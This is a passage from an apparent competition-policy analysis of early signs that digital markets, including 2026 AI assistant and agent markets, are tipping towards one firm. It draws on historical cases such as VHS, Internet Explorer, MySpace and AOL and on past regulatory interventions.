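The dashboard starts with a traditional index, the markup of price over cost, and adds indexes of how competition changes. The weight on each index varies between technologies and over time. Aoki is mainly concerned with whether newcomers can still challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can shut them out.

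Flexible weights make sense, since entry probably matters more in a young market and switching more in a mature one. But they also let an authority pick the weights that give the result it wants. If it scores entry at 8 out of 10 and switching at 2, the average is 6.5 when entry counts three times as much, and 3.5 when the weights are reversed. It would be safer to publish the weights before collecting the data. Neither buyers' expectations nor new adopters' choices have their own index.

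Getting good data on the early signs may be harder than deciding how much weight to give each one. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines turnover, the volume of text processed, model downloads and web traffic. Companies deploy AI models in so many ways that comparable figures for the whole market are hard to find. Thomas recommends more research, especially surveys.

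### Statistical warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for warnings in how a single measurement fluctuates. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small shocks. Each reading then looks more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation), and the effects of separate shocks accumulate (higher variance).

In the urn model, a temporary lead fades more slowly as γ rises towards 1. Suppose a promotion lifts one of two equal products from 50% to 55% of users and then ends. After total adoption doubles, the product's share is 53.5% if γ is 0.5 and 54.7% if γ is 0.9. If γ is 1.1, its share grows to 55.4%.

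This signal appears only if the feedback strengthens gradually. A market with γ above 1 from the start has no stable split to return to, so its recovery can't slow down. One large distribution deal could also tip a market without any earlier change in its fluctuations.

Market data also usually cover too short a period. Suppose the correlation between one month's fluctuation and the next rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which would roughly double the variance. With two years of monthly data before the change and two years after, the measured rise in correlation would typically be only 1.4 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. Reaching two standard errors would take about eight years of data in total, but the median contest among the eight winners took four and a half years.

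The absence of a warning signal doesn't rule out tipping, even when the data are good. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that stable behaviour in one part of a system can mask a coming change in another until very late. For example, total user numbers might look steady while developers abandon the smaller products.

Early warning signals have a mixed record in other fields. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slower temperature recovery gave beekeepers no useful notice of a colony's collapse. It cites one study of false warnings of sudden sea ice loss and another of missed signals in exchange rates. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) found that measurement error also makes these signals less reliable for epidemics. *A dynamic systems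 approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) describes most of the evidence on social changes, such as the spread of electric cars, as narrative, limited in scope or based on expert opinion.

### A test on past markets

Four cases allow a rough test of the seven indicators. VHS and Internet Explorer tipped their markets and kept a market share above 80% for at least five years. Netscape in 1996 and MySpace in 2007 looked unbeatable and then lost. The two browsers competed with each other, so the test covers only three separate markets.

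A "hit" means an indicator favoured VHS or Internet Explorer before that product passed 80%, and the number shows roughly how many years earlier. A "miss" means the indicator suggested the market was still open. For Netscape and MySpace, a "false alarm" means the indicator suggested a lasting lead, and "correct" means it suggested the lead was vulnerable. A dash means there is no usable record. The scores are judgements made with hindsight. The rows run from the most to the least useful indicator.

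| Indicator | VHS | Internet Explorer | Netscape, 1996 | MySpace, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New adopters | Hit, 6 years | Hit, 2 years | False alarm | Correct |
| Contracts and alliances | Hit, 7 years | Hit, 4 years | Correct | – |
| Entry and funding | Miss | Hit, 1 year | Correct | Correct |
| Outside developers | Hit, 4 years | – | False alarm | Correct |
| Advantage a rival needs | Hit, 4 years | Hit, 2 years | False alarm | False alarm |
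| Expectations | Hit, 7 years | Hit, 2 years | False alarm | False alarm |
| Multi-homing by users | – | – | – | False alarm |
| Switching | – | – | – | – |

#### Video recorders

The earliest signs of lock-in came in 1977. Cusumano and colleagues report that after RCA chose VHS, GE, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes followed because they thought RCA's format would probably dominate the American market. In 1978 VHS also passed the test for new adopters, since it made up most of that year's production and a smaller majority of all machines made up to then.

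In 1980, VHS accounted for 70% to 90% of American tape dealers' revenue by one estimate, more than its share of worldwide machine production that year. Sony introduced slower recording speeds and better picture controls before its rivals in 1979, but its Betamax format still lost share.

New entry was a misleading sign that the video recorder market was still open, because Philips launched an expensive new machine with a third format in 1980, when VHS was already well ahead. Zenith, the leading American television brand, abandoned Betamax only in 1984, the year VHS passed 80% of production, which was too late to be a useful warning.

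#### Browsers

Most of the signs favoured Netscape in 1996. It had kept about 80% of a fast-growing market, so it must have been winning most new users. Developers wrote websites for its browser, which attracted more users. Microsoft's executives doubted that even a free browser of similar quality would win enough users, according to findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006).

Microsoft's response was the main evidence that Netscape would not keep its lead. Microsoft spent about $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and signed distribution deals with internet providers such as AOL. By late 1997, Internet Explorer was winning most new users, although Netscape still led in total use.

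In February 1998, Microsoft's forecasting model predicted that Internet Explorer's share would be 59% to 67% by the 2001 financial year. The analyst who ran it found that changing the assumptions made little difference. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed findings suggest one reason the forecast was too low. The model assumed that Internet Explorer would win 70% to 75% of new home connections, but by May, Microsoft estimated its share of all new connections at 76% and expected it to reach 88%. A forecast that holds a product's share of new adopters steady will underestimate its growth when the market is tipping toward it.

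Other signs appeared late. A Microsoft presentation in February 1998 found that many customers saw the browsers as equals and had no strong reason to switch. By then, this made it harder for Netscape to recover. In January 1999 an economist testified for the government that they knew of no serious new entrant.

#### MySpace

John Barrett, research director at Parks Associates, made the best-known case for a lasting MySpace monopoly. In TechNewsWorld's *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly*, he cited an August 2006 survey in which 70% of Yahoo 360's users also used other social networks, particularly MySpace. The same was true of Facebook's users. Only MySpace had many users who used no other network, so Barrett expected its rivals to remain marginal.

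The survey also showed that people were willing to keep pages on two sites (multi-homing). A MySpace user could join Facebook without giving up her MySpace friends, then leave MySpace once enough of them had joined Facebook too. Multi-homing could therefore also help the smaller sites grow, although Barrett treated it as one of their weaknesses.

In *Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?* (February 2007), the Guardian columnist Victor Keegan discussed Barrett's argument and noted that people who left MySpace would lose their network of friends unless the friends moved too. MySpace had over 153 million registered users, and its intrusive advertisements didn't seem to bother them. But registrations were a poor measure of attachment. Wilkinson and Thelwall later found, in *Social network site changes over time*, that only about one in ten members was active a year after joining.

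Figures for new visitors gave a better warning. The Media Leader's *MySpace Remains Most Popular Social Networking Site* lists visitors to seven growing sites in June 2006 and June 2007. Dividing each site's growth by the total gives these shares:

| | Share of visitors, June 2006 | Share of growth to June 2007 | Share of visitors, June 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MySpace | 49% | 34% | 42% |
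| Facebook | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| Five other sites | 41% | 38% | 39% |

MySpace still gained more visitors than Facebook, but its share of the growth in visitors was far below its share of total visitors. This showed that its lead was weakening, but not that Facebook would win. Social Media Today's *global social network usage* focused on the totals instead and suggested that reports of MySpace's demise "may be greatly exaggerated", since it had more than twice as many users as Facebook.

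The change was easier to see in Britain. Between January and July 2007, Facebook's reach rose from 5% to 24% of internet users, according to Comscore's *Bebo Becomes the Most Visited Social Networking Site in the UK* (2007). MySpace's rose from 27% to 32%, so the leader was still growing while a rival was catching up.

Developers also had a new reason to look at Facebook, which had opened its site to their programs about two months before Mail & Guardian's *If Facebook is just this year's AOL, is that bad?* (2007) appeared in July. Investors were still backing new social networks, which Barrett dismissed as "me too" sites.

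In August 2007, the Australian writer Stilgherrian (2007) forecast in *My prediction* that Facebook would win in the long term, arguing that rapid growth was the key to success online. In April 2008, only nine months after the worldwide visitor figures came out, Facebook overtook MySpace worldwide, according to Corbin (2008) in *Facebook Tops MySpace as Social Sites Globalize*.

### Which indicators deserve the most weight

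Across all the indicators, the test produced ten hits, one miss, seven false alarms and five correct signs of weakness. When an indicator pointed to lasting dominance, it was right ten times out of 17. Watching for a company with over half the market would have produced two hits and two false alarms. The indicators based on expectations and on the advantage a rival needs did no better.

New adopters' choices rank first among the signs because they correctly predicted the outcome in three of the four cases and anyone with the data can calculate them. They work badly in a very young market, where nearly everyone is a new adopter, which helps explain the false alarm over Netscape. Contracts have a slightly better record and gave earlier warnings, but hindsight may inflate that record, since the important deals are easy to pick out once the winner is known.

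The two signs complement each other. An authority that waited until both pointed to the same company would have had six years' warning about VHS and two about Internet Explorer, with no false alarm over Netscape. But this rule comes from these same cases, so it still needs testing on others.

Entry was also a good sign, but it gave no warning about VHS and only a year's warning about Internet Explorer. The sign based on outside developers was correct in two of three cases. Multi-homing by users ranks near the bottom because of one false alarm, and switching ranks last only because nobody seems to have recorded it in both directions. Both could still be useful with better data.

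These four cases are very thin evidence for any ranking, since guessing by coin toss would get at least three of them right 31% of the time. The cases are also famous, and none involves a product that remembers its users or acts for them.

How far ahead the warnings came varied as much as their accuracy. For VHS, new adopters' choices would have given enough warning to complete the four-and-a-half-year investigation and order in the earlier example, but every warning about Internet Explorer came too late for a process that long.

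## What the signs show for AI agents in 2026

A few companies dominate consumer assistants in 2026, but users are still moving between them and the market hasn't tipped towards one. The evidence on the other three markets is less complete. Nearly all the figures count people who open a chatbot, which is a poor measure of how much work they give to agents.

### Consumer assistants

Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app and web use, counts each assistant's unique users across its app and website. By that measure, ChatGPT's share of the world market fell below half for the first time in March 2026. *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. According to The American Bazaar, these shares represent 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. No other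 assistant had a share as large as 5%.

The French authority's figure of more than 84% comes from adding the three shares, which total 84.4%. Three firms can hold a large combined share while their individual shares change a lot. ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026).

In the United States, the combined share of the top three chatbots even rose while the leader's share fell. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on app use, puts ChatGPT's share of daily users at 45.3% in January and 38.1% in April. Gemini stayed at about 25% and Claude rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, so the three together went from about 72% to 76%.

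Later figures show no steady trend. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion in November, and that Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August. ChatGPT began the year with about two-thirds of web visits to chatbots, lost share, and has since regained some of it. Claude's share of American daily app users reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August.

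The size of ChatGPT's lead depends heavily on what is counted:

| What is counted | Date | Source | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly users, app and web, worldwide | May 2026 | Sensor Tower | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Daily app users, United States | August 2026 | Apptopia | Largest | 17.2% | 14.4% |
| Web visits, worldwide | October 2026 | International Business Times | Largest | About 25% | 11.7% |
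| Sessions, app and web, six chatbots, worldwide | September 2026 | Graphite | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Graphite, a marketing agency, counts every time someone opens a chatbot, so a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts for much more than one who tries Gemini once a week. The 46% and the 81% would be consistent if the average ChatGPT user opened it about five times as often as the average user of a rival opened theirs.

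Estimates of time spent fall in between. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives monthly averages of about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the user numbers gives ChatGPT about 71% of the total time spent on the three. Time spent matters for lock-in because an agent learns more about someone who uses it every day.

All these estimates are rough. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million users in May, fewer than the 750 million that Google's parent company had announced in February, according to Fortune (2026). Sensor Tower also counted more than 67 billion visits to generative AI websites in the first quarter, or about 22 billion a month, while Similarweb's average for the year to May was 9.5 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*). In an earlier study, *AI Is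 Much Bigger Than You Think*, Graphite checked its web data against several sites' own records but couldn't check its data for apps, which accounted for 83% of use.

#### New adopters

The session counts allow a rough version of the test for new adopters. Total sessions grew by 37% in the year to September 2026. If ChatGPT started that year with the 89% share that Graphite found in late 2025, it won a little under 60% of the growth, more than any rival. That is still far below its existing share, so ChatGPT fails the test for tipping. MySpace was in a similar position in 2007.

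The calculation has two weaknesses. Session counts don't separate new users from existing ones who became more active, and the 89% covers five chatbots instead of six. The average also hides a recent rise in ChatGPT's sessions, which were roughly flat until June. ChatGPT therefore probably won a much larger share of new use over the summer than over the whole year. If that continued for a few more quarters, the test could give the opposite result.

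Growth in American chatbot use may also be ending. Apptopia's September brief reports that daily users of chatbot apps fell by 3.4% in August, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was merging with another app. It was the third monthly fall in a row and left the total 13.9% below its May peak. School and university holidays might explain some of this. But if most Americans who want an assistant now have one, a newcomer will have to take users from its rivals.

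#### Switching and the advantage a rival needs

The clearest case of switching came in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. Huang reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about three times their usual level, and that many of those users appeared to move to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for the first five days of March.

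Claude's share of American daily app users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, so a small product can still gain a large share of the market quickly. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon* suggests that people haven't used any one chatbot long enough to become very loyal to it.

But a political dispute started that movement, and a new model alone may do much less. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, and Grok's American downloads rose by 16.6% that month, but its daily users rose by only 1.9%. ChatGPT users showed little interest. This is only one release, the data cover only part of its first month, and Grok 4.6 may not have been better than what ChatGPT users already had.

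Uninstalls and downloads also can't show how many people switch between assistants in each direction. Someone who installs Claude may keep using ChatGPT, and someone who deletes the ChatGPT app may still use the website.

#### Multi-homing

The French authority found that people often use several agents. Regularly using more than one seems much less common, at least on American phones. In the second quarter of 2026, Apptopia found that 86% of users used one chatbot app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more, counting only apps a person opened at least five times in a month. An earlier count that required opening an app only once found more overlap, so many people seem to try a second app without adopting it.

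The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 14%, since someone who uses ChatGPT on her phone and Claude in a browser at work would count as having one app.

Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their old app in the 30 days before and the 30 days after they downloaded a new one. Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude then spent more time in Grok, and Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT spent more time in Claude. Only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent less time in their old app, by 13.5%. Trying a rival is therefore weak evidence that someone is about to leave, although it was stronger evidence for users of ChatGPT, the market leader, than for users of the other apps.

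#### Memory-import tools

Anthropic began promoting its memory-import tool in March, the same month as the dispute over military work, so download figures can't separate the effects of the two. Counts of completed imports would help, especially if they showed how many people had stopped using their old assistant three months after importing.

A tool that worked well in March may also be much less useful in 2028. Someone who left ChatGPT in March was mostly leaving a chatbot, so a text file of her preferences and past projects covered much of what she stood to lose. Newer personal agents can also hold access to a user's accounts, which the tools can't transfer.

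#### Defaults and spending

Default placement has had mixed results. Gemini's share of daily app users worldwide rose from 9% to 25% between August 2025 and February 2026, and Apptopia points to Google's control of Android and Search as a reason. Colville's overview of how Google and Microsoft tie their assistants to their other businesses lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products. Yet daily US users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell 84% between March and July, from 1.1 million to 181,000. Microsoft's placement may work better inside firms, where the employer chooses the software.

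Meta AI's rise is just as ambiguous. By August it had passed Gemini to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7% of daily users. But its churn rate, the share of users who stop using it, was 53%, so evidently many users were not attached to it.

Spending favours the leader more than user numbers do. ChatGPT earned more than any other app worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and Claude came eighth, according to a Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. ChatGPT's share of American digital advertising also rose from under 0.2% to nearly 0.5% in one quarter. Anthropic has the highest proportion of paying users, at 13%.

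### Workplace and coding agents

User counts are even less useful for workplace agents, because a single contract may cover thousands of employees. Better measures are each supplier's share of spending, its contract lengths, how many clients renew, and how many move a working process to a rival.

Public statements by buyers and suppliers are less precise, but they suggest that large firms can still change suppliers for some of their work. Nolan reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the French industrial company Schneider Electric, said the company often chooses relatively cheap models over the newest ones. Complaints about cost are weak evidence of switching, though, because a firm can complain for years and still renew its contract.

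Changes in pricing may make switching easier. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that since April 2026 Anthropic has charged business subscribers both for each user's licence and for the text its models process. Under a flat fee, a client that moves a tenth of its work to a rival pays twice for that work until the contract ends, whereas a client that pays by use starts saving immediately. Paying by use doesn't reduce the cost of rebuilding instructions, tests and access rights.

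Banks have shown they can remove a supplier at short notice. JPMorgan took Claude off the list of AI tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of how it read Anthropic's licence terms, and Goldman Sachs had already made a similar decision for the same reason. The list suggests JPMorgan was already using several suppliers, but it doesn't show how much work staff lost when Claude was removed.

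SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor is a sign of concentration, since it removed an independent competitor. But SpaceX also owns Grok, which has been losing consumers, and the purchase gives SpaceX a way into a market where it was weaker. The effect on competition depends partly on whether Cursor's users can still choose other companies' models. An authority could track that by measuring how much of the tool's work each model does.

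### Shopping agents

Agents still send shops very few customers. In France, they account for less than 5% of traffic to online merchants, a share forecast to reach nearly 25% by 2030. The share is lower in the United States, where chatbots supplied more than 1.5% of visits to Walmart and Target, which both work with AI assistants, and a smaller share at Amazon, which restricts their access. Home and garden shops as a group got just over 0.35% of their visits from chatbots in the first quarter of 2026.

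Chatbots sent an estimated 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September, and ordinary search results sent 28 times as many. These figures come from *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026), a post on a data seller's blog.

The French forecast is ambitious but not absurd. If the current share is 5%, it has to double about every 21 months to reach 25% by the middle of 2030. If it is 1.5%, as at the large American retailers, it has to double about once a year. Chatbots' share of visits to electronics shops rose nearly fourfold between late 2024 and early 2026, doubling every seven or eight months. But that growth started from almost nothing, and less than 1% of French web pages may be structured well enough for an agent to recommend a product reliably.

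Visits are also the wrong measure of shopping agents; the useful one is the value of the orders each agent completes, which in France was still zero in July. A chatbot that recommends a kettle and sends the user to a shop creates a visit, but an agent that buys the kettle itself may create none that the shop would recognise as a customer's. If agents began to complete purchases, traffic from chatbots could fall while their influence over sales grew.

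Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has a longer record. Shoppers who use it are almost twice as likely to buy as those who don't. This doesn't show that Rufus doubles sales, because people who ask detailed questions about a product were probably already closer to buying it.

One figure does suggest that a single company could gain bargaining power early. At 91% of the 1,000 websites, ChatGPT sent more visits than any other chatbot. It may have led only narrowly at many of them, but a retailer that wants customers from AI currently has to deal with OpenAI first.

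### Protocols

The strongest sign that the market has not yet locked in to one shopping protocol is that important companies support more than one. Stripe, OpenAI's partner in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, also belongs to the coalition behind Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, along with Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour and Visa. Both protocols can work through MCP, which makes it cheaper for a merchant to support both.

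MCP itself is further ahead. Its development kits had almost 100 million downloads a month at the end of 2025, according to the French authority. Downloads exaggerate adoption, since one developer's automatic tests may download the same kit hundreds of times. The number of merchants and payments using each protocol would be a better sign of which is winning.

### Why chatbot users are a poor measure of delegated work

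Sensor Tower's May figures cover the market just before personal agents reached ordinary consumers. They show which companies had an audience to offer an agent to, but not which company's agent people would trust with their bank accounts.

Most chatbot use isn't delegation. Graphite cites a study by OpenAI and Harvard of about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Of these, some 52% asked for information or advice, 35% asked ChatGPT to produce something and 14% did neither. Even the 35% were mostly requests such as rewriting an email, which the user then sends herself.

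User counts also don't reflect how much work each user delegates. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that visits and time spent don't measure how much text a model processes in each session. An agent's task may involve processing up to 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary request, according to research cited by the French authority. If one request in a hundred were that large, those requests would account for about 91% of all the text processed. A company with few users could therefore be doing most of the delegated work.

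Claude may have been an example. In December 2025 it had 1.3% of American daily app users, but its heaviest users spent an average of 186 minutes a day in the app, up from 39 in June, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT's heaviest users spent 139 minutes. Time in an app is also a flawed measure, because an agent that works alone for three hours may need only two minutes of its user's attention.

The most valuable missing figure is how many tasks each company's agent completes, counted separately for people using their first agent and people who already had one. Suppose ChatGPT's share of chatbot users falls further, to 40%, while 70% of people who delegate a purchase for the first time choose its agent. The published shares would make the market look increasingly competitive when it was starting to tip.

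The next most useful figure would be how many people who have connected an agent to their email or bank switch to a rival each year, and how many switch the other way. If a survey began now, while there are few such users, by the time there were many it would have two or three years of records, enough to tell whether leaving was getting harder.

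## Actions taken before a winner was settled

Governments have sometimes acted while a digital market was still open, with mixed results. Of the five early actions described here, two had lasting benefits: legal pressure on IBM, after which it priced its software separately, and rules that let people keep their phone number when they changed operator. Rules for airline reservation systems helped only partly, Microsoft found a way around its 1995 settlement, and a condition on AOL's messaging service didn't achieve its aim. In a sixth case, governments chose not to act and let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp.

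An early action can end in three ways. It may succeed, so nobody needs it any more. Technology may change so that the obstacle the action addressed no longer matters. Or the firm may get around the rule, which stays in force while the problem continues.

| Case | First concern | Action | End | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM's software prices | 1968 | June 1969 | IBM never reversed it | Succeeded |
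| Airline reservation systems | Early 1980s | 1984 | July 2004 | Technology moved past it |
| Microsoft's licences | 1990 | July 1994, final in August 1995 | Early 2002 | Microsoft found a way round it |
| Mobile number portability, United States | 1996 | November 2003 | Still in force | Succeeded, and still needed |
| AOL's messaging | 2000 | January 2001 | August 2003 | The danger faded by itself |
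| Facebook's purchases | 2012 and 2014 | None: authorities cleared both | – | – |

IBM and Microsoft each already dominated an older market when the government acted. The action came early only for a neighboring market, which was business software for IBM and browsers for Microsoft.

### IBM's software

In the 1960s IBM, the largest computer maker, included software, training and engineers' help in the price of its machines. Independent software companies had to compete with products that looked free. In December 1968 IBM's chairman, Tom Watson Jr., announced a task force on separate pricing. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969, and on June 23 the company announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services. *40th Anniversary of the Independent Software Industry* (2009) treats that day as the start of the independent software industry.

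No court had ordered IBM to change its pricing. In a 1985 interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), IBM insiders agreed that the original motive was to ward off antitrust suits. The threat of a court order therefore changed IBM's pricing within months. The government dropped its suit in 1982, after 13 years of litigation that produced no order.

*A personal recollection* (Grad, 2002) says that many people consider the decision pivotal for the growth of business software. It probably wasn't the only cause, since a few companies were already selling programs by then. The decision also harmed IBM's systems engineers, who helped customers use their machines, according to a former IBM executive interviewed in *Arch McGill* (1985).

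### Keeping a phone number

Mobile customers who changed operator once had to give everyone a new number. Singapore removed this obstacle in 1997 by introducing number portability, which lets customers keep their numbers. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ordered mobile operators in 1996 to offer portability, but it postponed the deadline several times, and portability began only in November 2003.

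Prices fell by 5.4% afterwards, or about $130 over a two-year contract, according to *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025), which compared American phone plans from January 2003 to June 2004. Operators with larger market shares cut their prices more. Verizon and AT&T cut theirs by almost the same percentage, but Verizon, which had the best service, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, while AT&T, which had the worst, lost 4.2. Many AT&T customers had apparently been putting up with poor service to keep their numbers.

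*The economic impact of wireless number portability* found that the American price cuts went mostly to heavy users: prices fell by 6.8% for plans with the most minutes and by 1% for those with the fewest. Portability started everywhere at about the same time, so it is hard in both studies to separate its effect from other causes of falling prices.

Countries introduced portability at different times, so comparing them helps with this problem. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) used data from 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Prices fell where the rules required operators to transfer a number within five days, though the effect took about a year to appear. Lyons found no effect on prices where the rules allowed more time.

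British experience shows that the speed of phone number transfers matters. A transfer originally took 25 days on average, and only 12% of households that changed operator kept their number. After the average fell to five days, 18% did. Among businesses, the share rose from half to 80%.

Lower switching costs don't always lead to visible price cuts. Lyons cites a South Korean study in which number portability reduced switching costs by more than 35% and more people switched, but prices only continued their earlier decline. The benefits look larger in Europe, where Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2016) estimate in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* that portability gained consumers in 15 EU countries €880 million a quarter, or 15% of the total improvement in that period.

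Portability does not necessarily weaken the market leader either. Keller, Miller and Wei cite evidence that portability made markets less concentrated but widened the profit gap between the leader and other operators.

A phone number is also unusually easy to move. For AI agents, a rule that let users transfer stored memory but not permissions, such as access to a bank account, might have little effect. The five-day result suggests a deadline for the transfer would matter as much as the right to transfer.

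### Airline reservation systems

American Airlines and United began putting their reservation terminals in travel agencies in 1976. Travel agents usually booked a flight from the first screen, so an airline that owned a system could win passengers by listing its own flights first. Rivals couldn't leave these systems because they needed the travel agents' business.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, banned this display bias and required each system to charge all airlines the same fees. The Department of Transportation later took over the rules and kept adding to them. For example, its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (1997) prohibited contract clauses that stopped an airline from choosing how fully to take part in a system.

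The rules lasted almost 20 years. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of them at the end of January 2004 and the rest, including the ban on display bias, on July 31. By then, according to Route Fifty's *Transportation to lift rules on airline reservation systems* (2004), no American airline owned a reservation system, and travellers could buy tickets online.

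It is less clear how much the rules achieved. They gave smaller airlines some protection while travel agents sold nearly all tickets. But the Department of Justice (2003) recommended much less regulation, partly because many of the rules had been ineffective. Requiring equal fees may even have weakened competition, since a system that had to charge every airline the same price had little reason to offer any of them a discount. As the rules ended, the systems changed their prices and signed up more airlines to schemes that gave them discounts in return for fuller listings, according to Business Travel News' *GDSs Rework Pricing As DOT Discards Regulations* (2004). Travel managers warned their clients to watch for display bias again.

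The same concern could arise if a retailer owned a shopping agent. The airline case suggests that a rule against biased listings can hold for many years, but the rule leaves the owner's bargaining power mostly intact.

### Microsoft's 1995 settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, began investigating Microsoft in 1990, and the Justice Department took over in 1993. The main complaint concerned "per processor" licences. A computer maker with such a licence paid Microsoft for every machine it sold with a given type of chip, so if it installed a rival's operating system, it paid for two. These licences covered about 60% of the copies of MS-DOS that Microsoft sold to computer makers in the 1993 financial year, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994).

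For operating systems, this action came late, since the government dated Microsoft's monopoly to the mid-1980s at the latest. The company agreed to stop using the licences from July 15, 1994, but a judge refused to approve the settlement in February 1995, and it became final only on August 21, after an appeal. The settlement was due to run for six and a half years, and Windows stayed dominant throughout.

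The settlement could have been an early intervention in the browser market, because Netscape released its first browser five months after the two sides signed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1995) could cover browsers without anyone having foreseen them, because it barred Microsoft from making computer makers take any other product as a condition of getting Windows. But the same clause said this did not stop Microsoft from "developing integrated products".

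Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows 95 and prohibited computer makers from removing it. The Justice Department went back to court in October 1997, and in December a judge temporarily banned the practice. The ban changed little because Microsoft could comply by letting computer makers hide the browser's icon, which left its code in place.

On June 23, 1998, the D.C. Circuit appeals court overturned the ban in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998). The judges were inclined to see Windows 95 and Internet Explorer as a genuine integration, which the settlement allowed. By then, four years had passed since Microsoft signed the settlement, and Internet Explorer was within months of catching up with Netscape. The government had already started a new, much larger case.

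### AOL's messaging service

In January 2000 the internet provider AOL and the media company Time Warner announced their merger. AOL ran the largest instant-messaging services in the United States and had repeatedly refused to let users of rival services exchange messages with its own users.

The FCC (2001) explained why a large company might do this. If several messaging services are about the same size, each gains by connecting to the others, because one that stays out cuts its users off from most people. A much larger service can gain by refusing, because its own users lose a few contacts while its rivals' users lose most of theirs and have a reason to switch. The FCC feared that AOL would use Time Warner's cable network and programmes to extend its lead from text messages to video. It warned that the "window of opportunity" to protect competition might be narrow, because the market was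 changing quickly.

The FCC approved the merger of AOL and Time Warner in January 2001 on the condition that the merged company would not offer new streaming-video messaging over its broadband network until it opened its messaging service to rivals. The company could do this by adopting a recognised technical standard or by signing contracts with competitors, one at first and two more within 180 days. It could also ask the FCC to lift the condition by showing that circumstances had changed. Otherwise, the condition would expire after five years.

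AOL never connected its service to its rivals' in this way. It went without the video feature and in April 2003 asked the FCC to lift the condition, citing these shares of users:

| | AOL | Microsoft | Yahoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2000 | 75.3% | 10.7% | 14.0% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% | – | – |
| February 2003 | 58.5% | 22.3% | 19.3% |

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) dates the two earliest figures for Microsoft and Yahoo to October 2000. But they are probably from March, since they add up to 100% only with AOL's March figure.

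In August 2003, the FCC voted three to two to lift the condition. The majority reasoned that in a tipping market the leader's share should rise as the market grows, but AOL's had fallen. The dissenters replied that AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined, and that the figures mixed consumers with businesses, for which network effects mattered less.

The condition can't explain most of AOL's decline, because its share fell about 14 points in the nine months before the FCC acted and only three in the two years after. Some of the later fall may come from an October 2002 change in how the research firm counted users.

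The test for new adopters would have given good reason, before the FCC acted, to doubt that the market was tipping towards AOL. Even if the number of users doubled between March and December 2000, AOL won only about 48% of the growth, far below its existing share. This wasn't conclusive, since Microsoft and Yahoo had launched their services only in mid-1999 and newcomers usually do well on this test at first.

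The condition also had a design flaw. FCC chairman Michael Powell, who had opposed it from the start, pointed out that Microsoft and Yahoo had little incentive to connect with AOL, because doing so would let a strong competitor into video messaging. Both companies already offered video chat, and neither asked the FCC to keep the condition. Of the three ways an action can end, this case comes closest to technology making the action obsolete, but the danger had begun to fade before the FCC imposed the condition.

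### Facebook's purchases

Facebook announced in April 2012 that it would buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with about 30 million users, for $1 billion. Britain's Office of Fair Trading cleared the purchase in August, and the FTC closed its investigation the same month. The British authority saw several other photo apps as competitors and thought Instagram was unlikely to become a strong rival to Facebook for advertising.

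In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, which had about 450 million users, for $19 billion. The FTC allowed the purchase in April, and the European Commission approved it on October 3. The Commission thought that messaging apps changed too quickly for a large market share to mean much, and that people could easily use several. The FCC had been similarly reassured by people's use of several services when it lifted its restrictions on AOL.

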